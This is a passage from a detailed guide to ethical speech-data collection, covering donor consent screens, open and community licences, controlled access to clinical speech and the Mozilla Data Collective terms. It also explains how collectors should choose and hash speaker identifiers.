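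Children may take part only with a guardian, according to Common Voice's entry in the Digital Public Goods Alliance registry. In *Collecting Children's Voices*, a Mozilla forum user quoted terms requiring a parent's consent and supervision for anyone aged 19 or under, and asked how this worked in practice. A site that lets people record without an account has no obvious way to check whether these conditions are met.

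### How the three flows compare

| | Speech Commands | Kyutai | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes separated | No, one agreement covers everything | Yes on the consent screen, but the terms license both uses together | No, one agreement covers everything |
| Risks named | Warden describes no warning | Cloning and weak enforcement | A list of what becomes public, but no warning in the agreement line |
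| Proof of consent kept | A cookie, and a random code on each clip | Email address, choices, date and time | Email address linked to recordings, for account holders only |
| Speaker verified | No | Yes, with random sentences | No, reviewers check only the words |
| Refusal without cost | Yes for volunteers; Warden does not describe the terms for paid workers | Yes, and Kyutai says so | Yes, and personal details are optional |

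Kyutai did better on most points, although it also asked for the riskiest permission. Speech Commands collected isolated words for software that recognizes spoken commands, and one-second clips of "Yes" or "Left" are poor material for imitating a speaker, even one who contributed 135 of them. A project that publishes ten seconds of a person's natural speech for use in a speech generator should give donors a fuller explanation.

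### Proof without names

Email addresses let Kyutai show who agreed to what, and find the right recording if a donor writes back. They also let anyone who obtains the records put a name to a voice. Kyutai lists courts and law enforcement among those who may receive the address, and a hacker could steal it. To limit the danger, Kyutai archives the consent records at once and lets staff see them only when necessary, for instance to answer a request. An unconfirmed address is weak proof of consent because anyone can type someone else's, so a site that relies on email should send a confirmation link.

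Warden had no such records to lose, but if a speaker asked Google today to remove their clips, nobody could look up their name. Unless the speaker had kept the random code from their visit, someone would have to compare their voice with that of every speaker in the dataset. Exercising this privacy right would therefore require the kind of matching that the speaker presumably wanted to avoid.

Common Voice donors can end up in the same position by accident. Mozilla tells account holders who want their recordings deleted to ask before deleting their profile, because afterwards it cannot link the recordings to them. A donor who deletes the profile first, perhaps hoping for more privacy, can no longer have the recordings removed from the database.

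A withdrawal code lets donors remove their recordings without giving a name or email address. At the end of a session, the site shows the donor a long random code and stores a matching entry with the recordings. Anyone who later presents the code can have those recordings removed, and a thief who copies the database gets no addresses. However, some donors will lose the code, and the collector can't contact donors when something changes, such as a plan to use the recordings for a new purpose. An optional email field lets donors choose between these drawbacks and the risk of a leaked address, provided the site explains both and the collector stores the addresses separately from the recordings.

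Collectors who keep donors' addresses should write to them when the privacy policy changes. Kyutai asks donors to check its policy frequently for changes, although it could write to them.

### Where consent fails

Tick boxes can separate purposes only while the collector controls the recordings. Suppose a donor lets Kyutai publish their voice but not train on it. Kyutai must leave the recording out of its own training, but anyone else can download it and train any model on it. Consent to open release therefore includes consent to training by strangers, and the collector should state this beside the box. The opposite choice, allowing training but not release, is more useful because it keeps the recording itself off the internet, although Kyutai may still publish a model trained on it.

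Consent can also become outdated as technology changes. An early Mozilla recruitment flyer for Common Voice told potential donors that the project would address biases in speech recognition, and that anyone could use the data to build and train "voice-enabled applications". By early 2019, Common Voice had about 1,400 hours of speech from more than 42,000 people, according to Mozilla. The average donor gave about two minutes, twelve times what Kyutai's speech generator now needs to imitate a voice. Google researchers had already imitated unfamiliar voices from a few seconds of speech in 2018, so specialists could have foreseen the risk of imitation, but most volunteers could not.

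The flyer's wording arguably covers voice cloning, since a speech generator is a voice-enabled application. But donors who were told about biased speech recognisers probably pictured a phone that understood their accent, so it would be a stretch to call their consent to cloning informed. Donors would probably welcome some other unforeseen uses. Mozilla Foundation reports that developers have used Common Voice to build software that detects faked audio, and a chatbot that helps women in the Democratic Republic of Congo understand their land rights. A collector can't list every future use, but it can tell donors that there will be unforeseen ones and that it won't be able to veto them.

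Bystanders never see a consent screen. Warden asked speakers to close the door to protect privacy, whereas Mozilla objects to background voices because they might cause software to detect words that aren't in the text, though it accepts a quiet hubbub. Reviewers are supposed to reject clips in which other people are speaking, but if two reviewers reject a clip, Mozilla releases it in a separate subset of the dataset. The voice of someone talking in the next room can therefore become public even after two reviewers have noticed it. A separate button for "someone else is speaking" would let Mozilla leave those clips out.

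The risk is greater when people record together. Mozilla's *Contribute to Common Voice*, a guide for event organisers, allows ten minutes for everyone to create an account and then has them record at the same time, splitting the group if the space is small or loud. It is also awkward to be the only person in a room of friends who won't take part. Organisers can make refusal easier by letting anyone choose from the start to review clips instead, a job the guide already includes.

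In unscripted speech, speakers can also reveal facts about people who aren't there. The Mozilla Foundation has extended Common Voice from read sentences to spoken answers in people's own words. Someone who answers a question about their family may mention a sister's illness without her consent. Consent screens for this kind of recording should ask speakers not to talk about other identifiable people, and reviewers should listen for such mentions.

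Paid workers find it harder to refuse than volunteers do. Warden describes the "I Agree" page only for his own site, not for the crowd workers who made some of his recordings. On a typical crowdsourcing platform, a worker who backs out after reading that the recordings will be public isn't paid for the time spent on the task. If the notice comes at the end, a worker who refuses loses the whole fee. Collectors can state in the task's advertisement that the recordings will be published, and pay for each recording whether or not the worker then agrees to publication. They would pay for some recordings they can't release, but could still use those for private testing if the worker agrees.

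### Consent in languages that people don't write

A written agreement is of little use to people who don't read the language they speak. Mozilla hopes collecting spontaneous speech will help "historically unscripted languages", among others, but the sign-up form on that part of the site relies on written terms.

Even when a language has a script, the explanation may not have been translated into that language. Mozilla Foundation cut the number of phrases that volunteers must translate before a language can launch from 824 to 300, which cover only the pages for speaking, listening, writing and reviewing. Communities can start collecting sooner, but possibly before anyone has translated the pages that explain the project. In Mozilla's translation tool, a volunteer had translated the slogan inviting people to speak up into Acehnese, but nobody had translated the list of what becomes public.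 Mozilla handled the translation of its legal documents separately. When those documents changed, CocoMo asked in *Update Terms and Privacy docs* which languages colleagues wanted to keep supporting.

Speakers can instead consent aloud, with someone who speaks their language explaining the project, answering questions and recording their agreement. The GDPR accepts an oral statement as consent. US rules for federally funded research also let ethics boards accept another form of record in communities where signing forms is not the norm, if the research carries no more than minimal risk. A collector might struggle to show that publishing a voice permanently carries so little risk.

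A recorded "yes" is weak evidence of consent if the recording leaves out the question. The collector should record the explanation and the answer in one file, and ask speakers to say in their own words how their recordings will be used. A speaker who says, for example, that recordings meant for a machine-learning dataset will go to a school has not understood the explanation.

Software can check part of the consent process. In *Voice Cloning with Consent*, a demonstration from Hugging Face, the speaker reads a sentence agreeing to the use of their voice with a named model, then an everyday remark, such as one about the smell of coffee. The cloning software unlocks only if the speech matches the text. It then uses the same recording to clone the voice, so one file contains both the agreement and the voice it covers. For an unwritten language, speakers could repeat the sentence after a recorded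 prompt, but the check also needs speech recognition software for that language, which is often what the project is trying to build.

A consent recording needs more protection than the dataset. It may contain the speaker's name, and anyone who obtained it could match the voice to every clip the speaker published.

### What people understand when they agree

Most people don't read long terms and conditions. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Given a quick way to join, 74% skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it would have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this clause.

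People also know little about what a voice can reveal. For *Personal information inference from voice recordings* (2022), Jacob Kröger and colleagues surveyed 683 people chosen to represent the UK population. Only 18.7% were at least somewhat aware that a recording can reveal information about physical and mental health. When asked about inferring personal information from speech in general, 42.5% had never thought about the possibility and 28.4% had rarely done so. Awareness was low even among people with professional experience in computer science or IT security.

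Kröger and colleagues then showed participants a short educational video, but the participants were still only moderately concerned afterwards. Their written comments suggest this was more because they couldn't think how anyone would misuse the information than because they understood the facts and didn't mind. If so, a consent text needs to give donors an example of how the information could hurt them, as well as list what a voice reveals.

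Research on medical consent suggests some ways to help speakers understand what they are consenting to. James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed 42 trials in *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research* (2004). Video and other multimedia significantly improved understanding in 3 of 12 trials, improved consent forms did so in 6 of 15, and longer conversations with staff did so in 3 of 5. Quizzing participants and correcting their mistakes did so in all 5 trials, although some participants may have memorised the answers without understanding them.

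None of these three studies tested people who donate recordings to open datasets. These volunteers may be more interested in speech technology than average, and so better informed, but they may also be more trusting, since they have come to help. A collector can easily check what its own donors understand by asking the first 50 what they think will happen to their recordings. If many get it wrong, the collector can rewrite the consent text.

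### A consent text for a small project

Suppose a university laboratory wants ten minutes of read sentences from each adult volunteer, for its own research and, where volunteers agree, for an open dataset. Its first screen could read:

> The speech laboratory at Northfield University is collecting recordings of adults reading sentences aloud. This takes about ten minutes. You can stop at any time. Nothing leaves your device until you have listened to your recordings and pressed "Send". You don't have to take part, and nobody will ask you why.

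This tells people who is collecting the recordings and how long it takes, and lets them refuse without consequence. The promise about the device has to be true, so the site must store clips locally, as Warden's did. If the laboratory recruits its own students, it should make sure their teachers don't find out who took part, and say so in the request.

The second screen asks for the permissions:

> What may we do with your recordings? You can tick one box or both.
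>
> ☐ Use them at the university to train and test speech recognition software. We will not share the recordings.
>
> ☐ Publish them on the internet. Anyone may then download them and use them for any purpose, including training software that speaks.
>
> If we publish your recordings, people who know you may recognise you. Software may match your voice to a video with your name on it. Someone could also make a computer speak in your voice, for example to phone a relative and ask for money. We cannot prevent this. If it worries you, we suggest leaving the second box empty.

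Both consent boxes start empty. The second covers publication and training by strangers together, because the laboratory can't separate them. The risks appear on the same screen as that box, so donors see them before they decide. The phone call is included because Kröger and colleagues found that people struggle to imagine misuse. A donor who is put off can still help with the private research.

The third screen prepares the donor to record:

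> Please record alone, with the door closed. We will first ask you to read two random sentences. A member of staff will listen to check that the same person made all your recordings. We will not publish those two sentences.

The first sentence protects bystanders, and the rest covers verification. A person does this check by listening, so the laboratory doesn't need to compute speaker embeddings for it. If the laboratory used software instead, it would need to add a box for explicit consent to voice matching. Someone with a voice-cloning tool could fool either the listener or the software.

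The last screen deals with proof and withdrawal:

> We keep a copy of this text, the boxes you ticked and the time. We do not ask for your name or email address. When you finish, you will see a withdrawal code. If you send it to us, we will delete your recordings from our files and from future versions of the dataset. We cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded. Without the code, we cannot find your recordings.
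>
> If we publish your recordings and you change your mind, can we delete every copy? ☐ Yes ☐ No

The laboratory stores the record under a random session identifier, so it can show what each donor saw and chose without knowing who they are. The closing question is a one-item version of the quizzes in Flory and Emanuel's review. A donor who answers "Yes" sees a short correction and returns to the second screen to choose again.

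The whole text is about 290 words long and takes a little over a minute to read, about as long as the students who opened the fake network's privacy policy spent on it. The laboratory still has to link to a full privacy notice with its contact details and retention periods, but donors who never open the notice will have read the facts most likely to change their minds.

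## Choosing a licence and terms for redistribution

Once speakers have agreed to publication, the collector must state what others may do with the recordings. Most open speech datasets use one of the standard free licences that the nonprofit Creative Commons writes for creative work. These licences cover copyright thoroughly but do not affect most of the speaker's privacy rights. A collector who wants more control can add terms or vet the people who ask for a copy, which makes the dataset less open.

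### The rights in one clip

Several people can have rights in a three-second clip, including whoever wrote the sentence being read. A collector who asks volunteers to read from a recent novel needs the novelist's permission. Speech Commands avoided this problem by recording words such as "Yes" and "Left", which nobody owns. Common Voice accepts only sentences that are in the public domain or whose owner has signed a CC0 waiver. Its *Community Playbook* includes a form for the waiver. However, according to Mozilla Common Voice, about 1.5 million of the 1.7 million sentences in its English collection come from Wikipedia, whose text is under a licence that requires credit. Mozilla's extraction tool takes at most three sentences from each article, which makes it easier to argue that Mozilla doesn't need permission.

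The recording itself can be subject to rights. EU law gives a right to whoever organises a recording, even if its content is ordinary. On a donation website, that could be the volunteer or the collector. A speaker who reads a literary text may also have a performer's right. US law protects a recording only if it shows some originality, which a single word spoken into a phone may lack. European database makers get a further right if they invested substantially in the collection. A collector should get the speaker's permission for any of these rights the speaker may hold, so that there is no need to work out who owns which right.

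Speakers also have rights over the use of their voices. Besides data protection rights, these can include publicity rights, which exist mainly in US state law and let people control the commercial use of their identity. Publicity rights used to matter mostly to celebrities, but since July 2024 Tennessee has given every individual a property right in their voice, which also covers simulations of it.

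### What CC0 and CC BY cover

The person who applies CC0 to a work, called the "affirmer", permanently waives their copyright and a list of related rights, for any purpose. The list in the legal text from Creative Commons includes "publicity and privacy rights pertaining to a person's image or likeness". Affirmers can waive only their own rights, so a company that applies CC0 to an archive of other people's voices does not waive the speakers' rights. In one copy of the plain-language summary, Creative Commons warns that commercial users may need permission from anyone else whose voice is in the work.

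A collector could try to close this gap by having speakers apply CC0 to their own clips, which would make each speaker the affirmer. But CC0's legal text mentions image and likeness, not voice, so a court would have to decide whether a voice is part of a likeness or falls under the list's catch-all for similar rights. The waiver also applies only as far as the law permits. People in the EU can't waive their right to withdraw consent, so they keep it no matter who applies CC0.

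Under a CC BY licence, the rights holder keeps the copyright and permits reuse with credit. Version 4.0, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 International Public License*, does not license publicity, privacy or similar rights. Licensors only agree not to assert such rights of their own where this would prevent the permitted reuse. For example, Creative Commons says that people who license a photograph of themselves can't then use their right of privacy to stop its distribution. Speakers who put recordings of their own voices online under CC BY would be in a similar position, apart from their rights under data protection law, but speakers whose recordings Google licensed would not, because Google is the licensor.

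| Right | Usual holder | Under CC0 | Under CC BY 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the sentence | Writer | Waived only if the writer agreed | Licensed only if the writer agreed |
| Rights in the recording | Speaker, collector or both | Waived by whoever applies CC0 | Licensed by whoever applies CC BY |
| Right in the database | Collector, if European | Waived | Licensed |
| Publicity rights in the voice | Speaker | Unaffected unless the speaker applied CC0, and perhaps even then | Unaffected unless the speaker is the licensor |
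| Data protection rights under the GDPR | Speaker | Unaffected | Unaffected |

### Permanent licences and temporary consent

CC BY, like CC0, is irrevocable, except that people who break its conditions lose their own permission. This permanence makes both useful to developers, who don't want to build a product on data that the owner might take back. But it conflicts with consent under the GDPR, which the speaker can withdraw.

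When a speaker withdraws, a company that already has recordings released under CC0 keeps its copyright permission to use them. But the company also needs a legal basis under the GDPR, and CC0 does not provide one.

Collectors can make this conflict worse by mixing up the two kinds of permission. Kyutai's *Terms of Use Unmute Voice Donation Project* allows donors to withdraw "at any time before submission", while its privacy policy promises deletion afterwards too. A donor who reads only the terms could conclude that they cannot withdraw after submitting. It would be clearer to state beside the licence that it covers copyright and related rights, and that speakers can still withdraw their consent to the use of their personal data. Creative Commons recommends that licensors mark material in which they know other people have privacy or publicity rights, and nearly every speech dataset contains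 such material.

### CC BY or CC0?

Warden chose CC BY for Speech Commands to allow scripted downloads and quick legal approval. He wanted to improve on collections such as TIDIGITS, a set of 25,000 spoken digit sequences available only under a commercial licence. CC0 would also have allowed scripted downloads, and Warden remarked that it made Common Voice very easy to build on.

The practical difference between CC BY and CC0 is that CC BY requires credit. A developer who publishes a mixture of 50 CC BY corpora must pass on 50 credits and say which recordings have changed, while CC0 requires neither. The credits are a nuisance, but they can show a collector where its recordings went, which is useful if a speaker later withdraws. CC BY lets the licensor choose a pseudonym for the credit, so a collector should ask users to credit the project and never the individual speakers.

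The choice makes almost no difference to privacy, because neither document prevents a stranger from cloning a voice. Stricter Creative Commons licences don't help much either. A ban on commercial use stops a law-abiding company, but not someone who wants to harass a former partner. A ban on sharing altered versions can do harm, since it would stop a researcher from publishing a copy with disguised voices.

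### Licences written by communities

Some communities object to CC0 because it lets a foreign company build a product from their speech and sell it back to them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people in ten days in 2018. It wrote the Kaitiakitanga ("guardianship") licence to keep control of the data, and regards itself as the data's guardian, not its owner. Te Hiku decides who may use the data and expects the benefits to return to the people who provided it.

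The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), drafted by researchers at the University of Pretoria, gives users in African and other developing countries terms close to those of an ordinary open licence, but requires users in richer countries to give something back to the community. The Esethu framework, which researchers tried out on a dataset of read isiXhosa speech in 2025, similarly aims to charge commercial users from outside Africa and spend the money on collecting more data.

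These licences address who profits from the recordings, which CC0 does not, but they are harder to use. A download script can't determine whether a multinational's office in Nairobi counts as an African user, and developers can't freely mix the recordings with data under other terms. Someone also has to answer requests and pursue people who break the rules, and a small community may lack the resources to do this. A guardian who reviews each request can turn away people with no good reason to want the recordings, but the licences don't disguise anyone's voice.

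Mozilla now gives language communities some of these options. In *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective*, Common Voice said it would offer them CC BY, CC BY-SA (which requires adaptations to carry the same licence) and customised licences such as NOODL, as well as CC0. In May 2026, the Mozilla Foundation announced a payment system in which uploaders set a price and keep the whole fee, and downloaders pay the platform an extra 5%. Anyone planning to sell recordings this way should first check whether any speakers are in Illinois, where the biometric privacy act forbids profiting from voiceprints even with consent.

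### Controlled access for clinical speech

Recordings that reveal an illness are often too sensitive for an open licence. *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) brings together 61 speech corpora in 17 languages for research on dysarthria, a group of speech disorders caused by damage to the nervous system. Of these, 31 include speakers with dysarthria. Nine of the 31 have open licences, but they contain only 10.5% of the speakers with dysarthria. About 82% of those speakers are in corpora that require a signed agreement or limit use to research. If one very large English collection is excluded, the share of speakers in openly licensed corpora rises to 26.2%.

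Bridge2AI-Voice, a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health, links voices to health information about people with voice, neurological, mood and respiratory disorders. It has two levels of access. The first release was based on 12,523 recordings from 306 participants but did not include the audio. Registered users who accepted a data use agreement could download spectrograms, which show how a sound's energy is spread over frequency and time, and other measurements. Researchers who want the audio must apply to a committee, and their institution must sign an agreement.

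Releasing spectrograms instead of audio gives speakers only limited protection, because speaker recognition software starts from similar measurements, and a detailed spectrogram keeps much of the information it uses. Registration and the agreement probably protect speakers more, because the project knows who has the data and can hold them to the terms. However, people without an institutional affiliation may never hear the recordings, and other scientists need approval before they can check a published result.

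### How Common Voice moved to the Mozilla Data Collective

Common Voice has moved partway from open download towards controlled access. Mozilla announced a new platform, the Data Collective, in 2025, and a first version opened on September 17, according to Mozilla Foundation. Common Voice had promised that old versions of its datasets would stay on its website and only future ones would move. But from October, Mozilla Foundation made Common Voice datasets available only through the Data Collective and asked researchers who needed a particular version to get in touch.

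To download Common Voice, people must now create an account on Mozilla's Data Collective platform and accept its terms, which require them to be at least 18. This ended anonymous, scripted downloads of the kind Warden wanted for Speech Commands, though account holders can get programmatic access. Mozilla now has a list of downloaders to contact after a withdrawal. The terms are also meant to reduce copies on other sites, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Mozilla Common Voice dataset*. In May 2026 the Data Collective became a separate British company.

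The announcement received only nine likes on the forum, but later downloads are better evidence of how users responded. Mozilla Foundation's old Hugging Face repository, *common_voice_13_0*, still recorded 2,066 downloads in a month after Mozilla had emptied it. Many of these probably came from scripts and tutorials that still pointed to the old address.

Organisations that upload datasets to Mozilla Data Collective accept separate terms, the *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025). Under these terms, they guarantee that they have every consent the law requires, and they are responsible for enforcing their own licence. The platform gets an exclusive right to host the dataset unless the uploader opts out. Uploaders also need written approval for any data that someone could reasonably use to create biometric identifiers, a requirement that, read literally, covers every speech dataset on the platform.

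### Do the new terms fit with CC0?

Common Voice still carries the CC0 label, so a person who downloads the English dataset gets three sets of rules at once:

- CC0 lets anyone copy and redistribute the recordings for any purpose.
- The platform's terms forbid attempts to identify speakers. They also forbid hosting a dataset elsewhere, "except as expressly permitted" by its licence.
- The datasheet forbids both identifying speakers and re-hosting, with no exception.

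The main hosting clause in Mozilla Data Collective's terms (2025) would seem to permit re-hosting a CC0 dataset, since CC0 expressly allows redistribution. But an appendix to the same terms, which applies in addition to the dataset's licence, bans redistribution without mentioning any exception. The Mozilla Common Voice datasheet adds to the confusion by listing "None provided" under special restrictions, immediately above the two bans.

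Releasing recordings under CC0 while restricting their use by contract may be legally defensible. CC0 waives copyright, but people can still promise by contract not to do something that copyright would allow. Creative Commons strongly discourages licensors from restricting its licences through separate agreements, but accepts that such agreements may bind the people who make them.

The ban on identifying speakers is compatible with CC0, because copyright doesn't govern whether someone may work out who is talking. The ban on re-hosting, however, removes the main freedom that CC0 gives. It also helps protect privacy, since copies on other sites can reach people who never agreed to the terms and do not appear on Mozilla's list of downloaders. Mozilla would be more honest with users if it replaced the CC0 label on future versions with a licence that included both bans. The data would then be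 harder to combine with other collections, but developers would at least know the rules.

Many people will read only the licence label. Muller and colleagues, who use Common Voice as a source of healthy speech, group all their CC0 corpora under "Unrestricted redistribution". That description fits CC0, but not a Common Voice release downloaded today.

Another clause requires users to make sure that the output of any model they build with a dataset contains no personal data. A cloned voice could well be personal data, so the clause might forbid cloning a Common Voice donor's voice. But donors shouldn't count on that, because the clause is in the appendix, does not mention voices, and applies to every kind of dataset on the platform.

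### Does the ban follow a copy?

Suppose a student downloads Common Voice and posts it on a file-sharing site, and a marketing firm takes a copy from there. The student has broken a contract, so Mozilla can close the student's account and seek damages. A court is unlikely to hold the firm to Mozilla's terms, which it never saw or accepted, even though they are written to bind anyone who uses "the Platform or any Dataset". Mozilla also cannot sue the firm for copyright infringement, because the recordings are under CC0.

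A copyright licence can make permission to copy a recording conditional on not identifying the speaker. Anyone who copies a protected recording needs permission, wherever they found it, and would lose that permission by breaking the condition. This works only if copyright or a similar right protects the recording, which is doubtful for very short clips in the United States. Collectors who choose CC0 give up this option.

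Some laws restrict a firm that tries to identify speakers in a dataset, even if it has signed no contract. If the GDPR applies, the firm needs an exception to the ban on using biometric data to identify people. Under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify personal data without the consent of the controller that de-identified it, with defences for purposes such as preventing crime. In a case involving Mozilla's Common Voice dataset, a prosecutor would first have to show that the recordings count as de-identified even though the speakers' voices are unaltered.

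Even a ban that clearly applies is hard to enforce. A person can match voices on a laptop at home, and nobody will notice unless they publish the result. Speakers who find out may not be able to sue under the terms, because the contract is between Mozilla and the downloader. The ban is still worth having because it gives companies and universities a clear reason to refuse such projects, but it does little to stop people who don't care about the rules.

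### Passing on rights when corpora are merged

Researchers often combine datasets, and each recording keeps its own restrictions. Muller and colleagues had to handle 24 types of licence, from CC0 to signed agreements between institutions. Seven of their corpora rely on informal arrangements, such as permission by email or the use of broadcast clips without an agreement. As a result, they cannot redistribute CANDOR's audio as a single dataset.

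Each corpus has a record of its licence, the signed agreement or email documenting it, the date of signature, and whether the terms allow redistribution and commercial use. The record also lists who controls the data, which institution looks after it, and which countries it has moved between. One Spanish-language corpus, for example, was transferred from Colombia to Mexico and then to the United Kingdom. A researcher can use the record to find out why a recording is in the collection and whom to ask about using it for a new purpose.

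The records contain much less information about what individual speakers agreed to. Muller and colleagues hold participants' consent forms for only a few corpora. For the rest, they rely on the original institution's ethics approval. They point out that approval for the original study does not automatically cover merging its recordings into a larger collection.

UGAkan, a corpus of Akan speech from Ghana, has an open licence that requires only credit, but the participants' consent form limits use to training a speech recognition model. A company that checked only the licence could use the recordings to build a speech generator, which the licence allows but the speakers never agreed to.

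For merged recordings, Muller and colleagues apply the strictest source rule separately to redistribution, commercial use, altered versions, storage and retention. Purpose is missing from this list, although it is exactly what the UGAkan form restricts. The following invented example adds it:

| | Corpus A (CC0) | Corpus B (non-commercial licence) | Corpus C (signed agreement) | Merged recordings |
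|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Yes | Yes, with credit | No | No |
| Commercial use | Yes | No | No | No |
| Altered versions | Yes | Yes | For internal use | For internal use |
| Cloud storage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Keep until | No limit | No limit | 2030 | 2030 |
| Purpose in the consent form | Any | Speech recognition | Any research | Speech recognition research |

Including Corpus C means the whole mixture must stay private. It is often best to leave such a corpus out, or to publish the others separately with a script that approved researchers can use to add it.

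Applying the strictest terms to a combined dataset does not always work, because some open licences forbid extra restrictions. A person who redistributes CC BY recordings may not add terms that stop recipients from sharing them. CC BY-SA requires adaptations to carry the same or a compatible licence, so nobody can mix CC BY-SA recordings with non-commercial ones in an adaptation and release it under a non-commercial licence. Keeping the corpora in separate folders under their original licences usually avoids the problem.

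Muller and colleagues allow publication of totals and other aggregate statistics, and don't regard releasing a trained model as redistributing the recordings. The agreement for their largest source supports this view if the model contains no more than a trivial portion of the data, so they require a test of whether a model can reproduce its training recordings before they release it. Another agreement forbids sharing "any derived data", which is broad enough to include a model, so they don't train released models on that corpus without written permission.

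### Matching the licence to the recordings

Each row of the table applies only if speakers have agreed to that kind of release. If several rows apply, the collector should follow the strictest.

| Recordings and purpose | Licence | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words from many adults, for teaching and small devices | CC BY, or CC0 if credit doesn't matter | Open download | No list of people to contact after a withdrawal |
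| Read sentences from many adults, for any use | CC0 or CC BY, with a separate promise not to identify speakers | Account required | The promise does not bind people who get a copy elsewhere |
| Natural speech long enough to clone, where speakers accept cloning | CC0 or CC BY | Account required | Nobody can control what the voice is made to say |
| The same, where speakers reject cloning | Custom licence that forbids imitation | Approval of each user | Misuse is hard to detect |
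| Speech from a community that wants a share of the benefits | NOODL, Esethu or Kaitiakitanga | As the licence requires, with a named body to answer requests | Costly to enforce and hard to combine with other data |
| A handful of speakers in a small language | Custom licence that forbids identification and re-hosting | Approval of each user | Neighbours may recognise the voices anyway |
| Speech that reveals illness, or children's speech | Signed data use agreement | Committee review, with audio separate from less sensitive data | Excludes many capable users |
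| Several corpora merged | Original licence for each corpus | As strict as the strictest source | One restrictive corpus can block release of the whole |
| Speakers agreed only to internal research | No public licence | Collector's own staff | Others cannot check the results |

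## Giving speakers identifiers and hashing them

Collectors must decide which speaker identifiers to attach to their recordings. They can hide whom a code stands for by choosing the code at random or by hashing an identifier, which converts it into a fixed-length code using a function that is hard to reverse. Both methods take little effort, but they protect only the label and do not change the voice in the recording.

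### Why datasets need speaker identifiers

Developers train a speech recogniser on one part of a dataset and test it on another. If the same person's clips are in both parts, the system can score well partly because it has learned that person's voice and microphone, and it will do worse on new speakers. Speaker identifiers let the collector keep all of a person's clips in one part.

Speaker identifiers also show how many people made a set of recordings. According to Mozilla Common Voice, the English part of Common Voice 25.0 has 68,091 clips in Scottish English from only 267 speakers. That is an average of about 255 clips per speaker, compared with about 26 across the whole English dataset. A developer who knows this can cap the number of clips per speaker so that a few prolific speakers don't dominate the Scottish English data.

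The collector also needs a way to find a speaker's clips when that speaker asks for deletion. The code for this doesn't have to be public.

Collectors can choose among four kinds of label:

| Identifier | What it groups | What the collector holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account code | Everything recorded from one account, possibly over years | Usually an email address | A leak can put names to voices |
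| Session code | Everything recorded in one visit | Nothing that names the speaker | A speaker who returns gets a new code |
| Code for each clip | Nothing | Nothing that names the speaker | Clips from one person can end up in both training and test sets |
| None | Nothing | Nothing that names the speaker | The collector can find a speaker's clips only by ear or with voice-matching software |

A collector can also keep the speaker codes private and publish only a list of which clips are for training and which are for testing. Users then get a fair test without being told which clips come from the same person, but they can't balance the data by speaker.

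### The codes in Speech Commands

Google's recording site gave each visitor a random session code of 16 hexadecimal digits, and Warden began every file name with this code. The site had no accounts, so the code was not linked to a name. To get as many different people as possible, the site also set a cookie that stopped visitors from recording again after they finished a session. But a cookie works in only one browser, so a volunteer who moved from a laptop to a phone could record twice and count as two speakers.

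Before release, Warden hashed the session codes down to eight digits. He did the same with speaker codes from other sources, such as the paid crowdsourcing sites, to remove any connection to worker IDs or other personal information. He kept the hash function stable, so recordings should keep their speaker codes when a later version of the dataset adds more people.

A hash function always gives the same output for the same input, but a small change to the input changes the whole output. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "abc" into 64 hexadecimal digits beginning ba7816bf, and "hello" into 64 beginning 2cf24dba. A collector who wants short codes can keep only the first eight digits.

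Speech Commands also uses a hash to assign each file to the training, validation or test set. The code for this, published with a tutorial, hashes only the part of the file name that holds the speaker's code, so all of a speaker's clips go to the same set and stay there in later versions, even as more speakers are added. This hash doesn't need to hide anything, because its input is already public and every user has to be able to repeat the calculation.

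Common Voice, by contrast, draws new sets for each release. Contributors explained this in *Data distribution among sets*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, after PKlumpp asked how the dataset keeps speakers apart. A speaker code never appears in two sets of the same release, but it can move to a different set in the next. A system trained on one release and tested on the next may therefore be tested on voices it was trained on. One user in the thread avoids this with a private split based on a hash of the speaker code, much like the one in Speech Commands.

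### When two speakers get the same code

Shortening a code makes it possible for two speakers to get the same one, which is called a collision. Eight hexadecimal digits allow 16⁸ combinations, or about 4.3 billion. That sounds like far more than any dataset could need, but each new speaker can collide with every earlier one, so the risk grows with the number of pairs. With *n* speakers and *N* possible codes, the expected number of colliding pairs is

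*n*(*n* − 1) / 2*N*

The 2,618 speakers in Speech Commands form about 3.4 million pairs. Dividing that by the 4.3 billion possible hash values gives a chance of about 0.08% that at least one pair would share a hash.

The same eight digits would be too few for a large project:

| Speakers | Pairs | Expected collisions with 8 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2,618 (Speech Commands) | 3.4 million | 0.0008 |
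| 99,724 (English Common Voice 25.0) | 5.0 billion | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 116 |

A collision merges two people into one apparent speaker. This does little harm to a training set, but if one of them asks for their recordings to be deleted, the other's could be deleted too. Keeping all 16 digits would reduce the expected number of collisions among a million speakers to about 0.00000003. Longer codes take up almost no extra storage, so a new project has no good reason to shorten them.

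### Guessing what went into the hash

An attacker can't easily reverse a hash, but can hash every likely input until an output matches. Whether this works depends on how many likely inputs there are.

Trying every possibility doesn't work against random session codes. There are about 18 billion billion possible codes of 16 hexadecimal digits, so a computer testing a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Even then, the attacker couldn't tell which one was real, because about 4.3 billion different session codes produce each eight-digit code. Even the right session code would identify only a visit by an unnamed person, unless the attacker also had the website's logs.

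Worker IDs can be much easier to guess. Suppose a crowdsourcing site numbers its workers from one to ten million. The same computer could hash every number in a hundredth of a second and compare the results with the published speaker codes. The attacker would find the right number for each worker, and only about one code in 430 would also match a wrong number by chance. The attacker could then link each voice to a worker account. Someone who had paid one of those workers to fill in a survey about depression could link the voice to the worker's answers.

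Email addresses aren't much safer. An attacker can't go through them in numerical order, but criminals trade long lists of leaked ones. Hashing a billion addresses would take about a second and would reveal the right one if it was on the list. Because the codes are so short, a wrong address would also match about one time in five, but that still leaves very few candidates.

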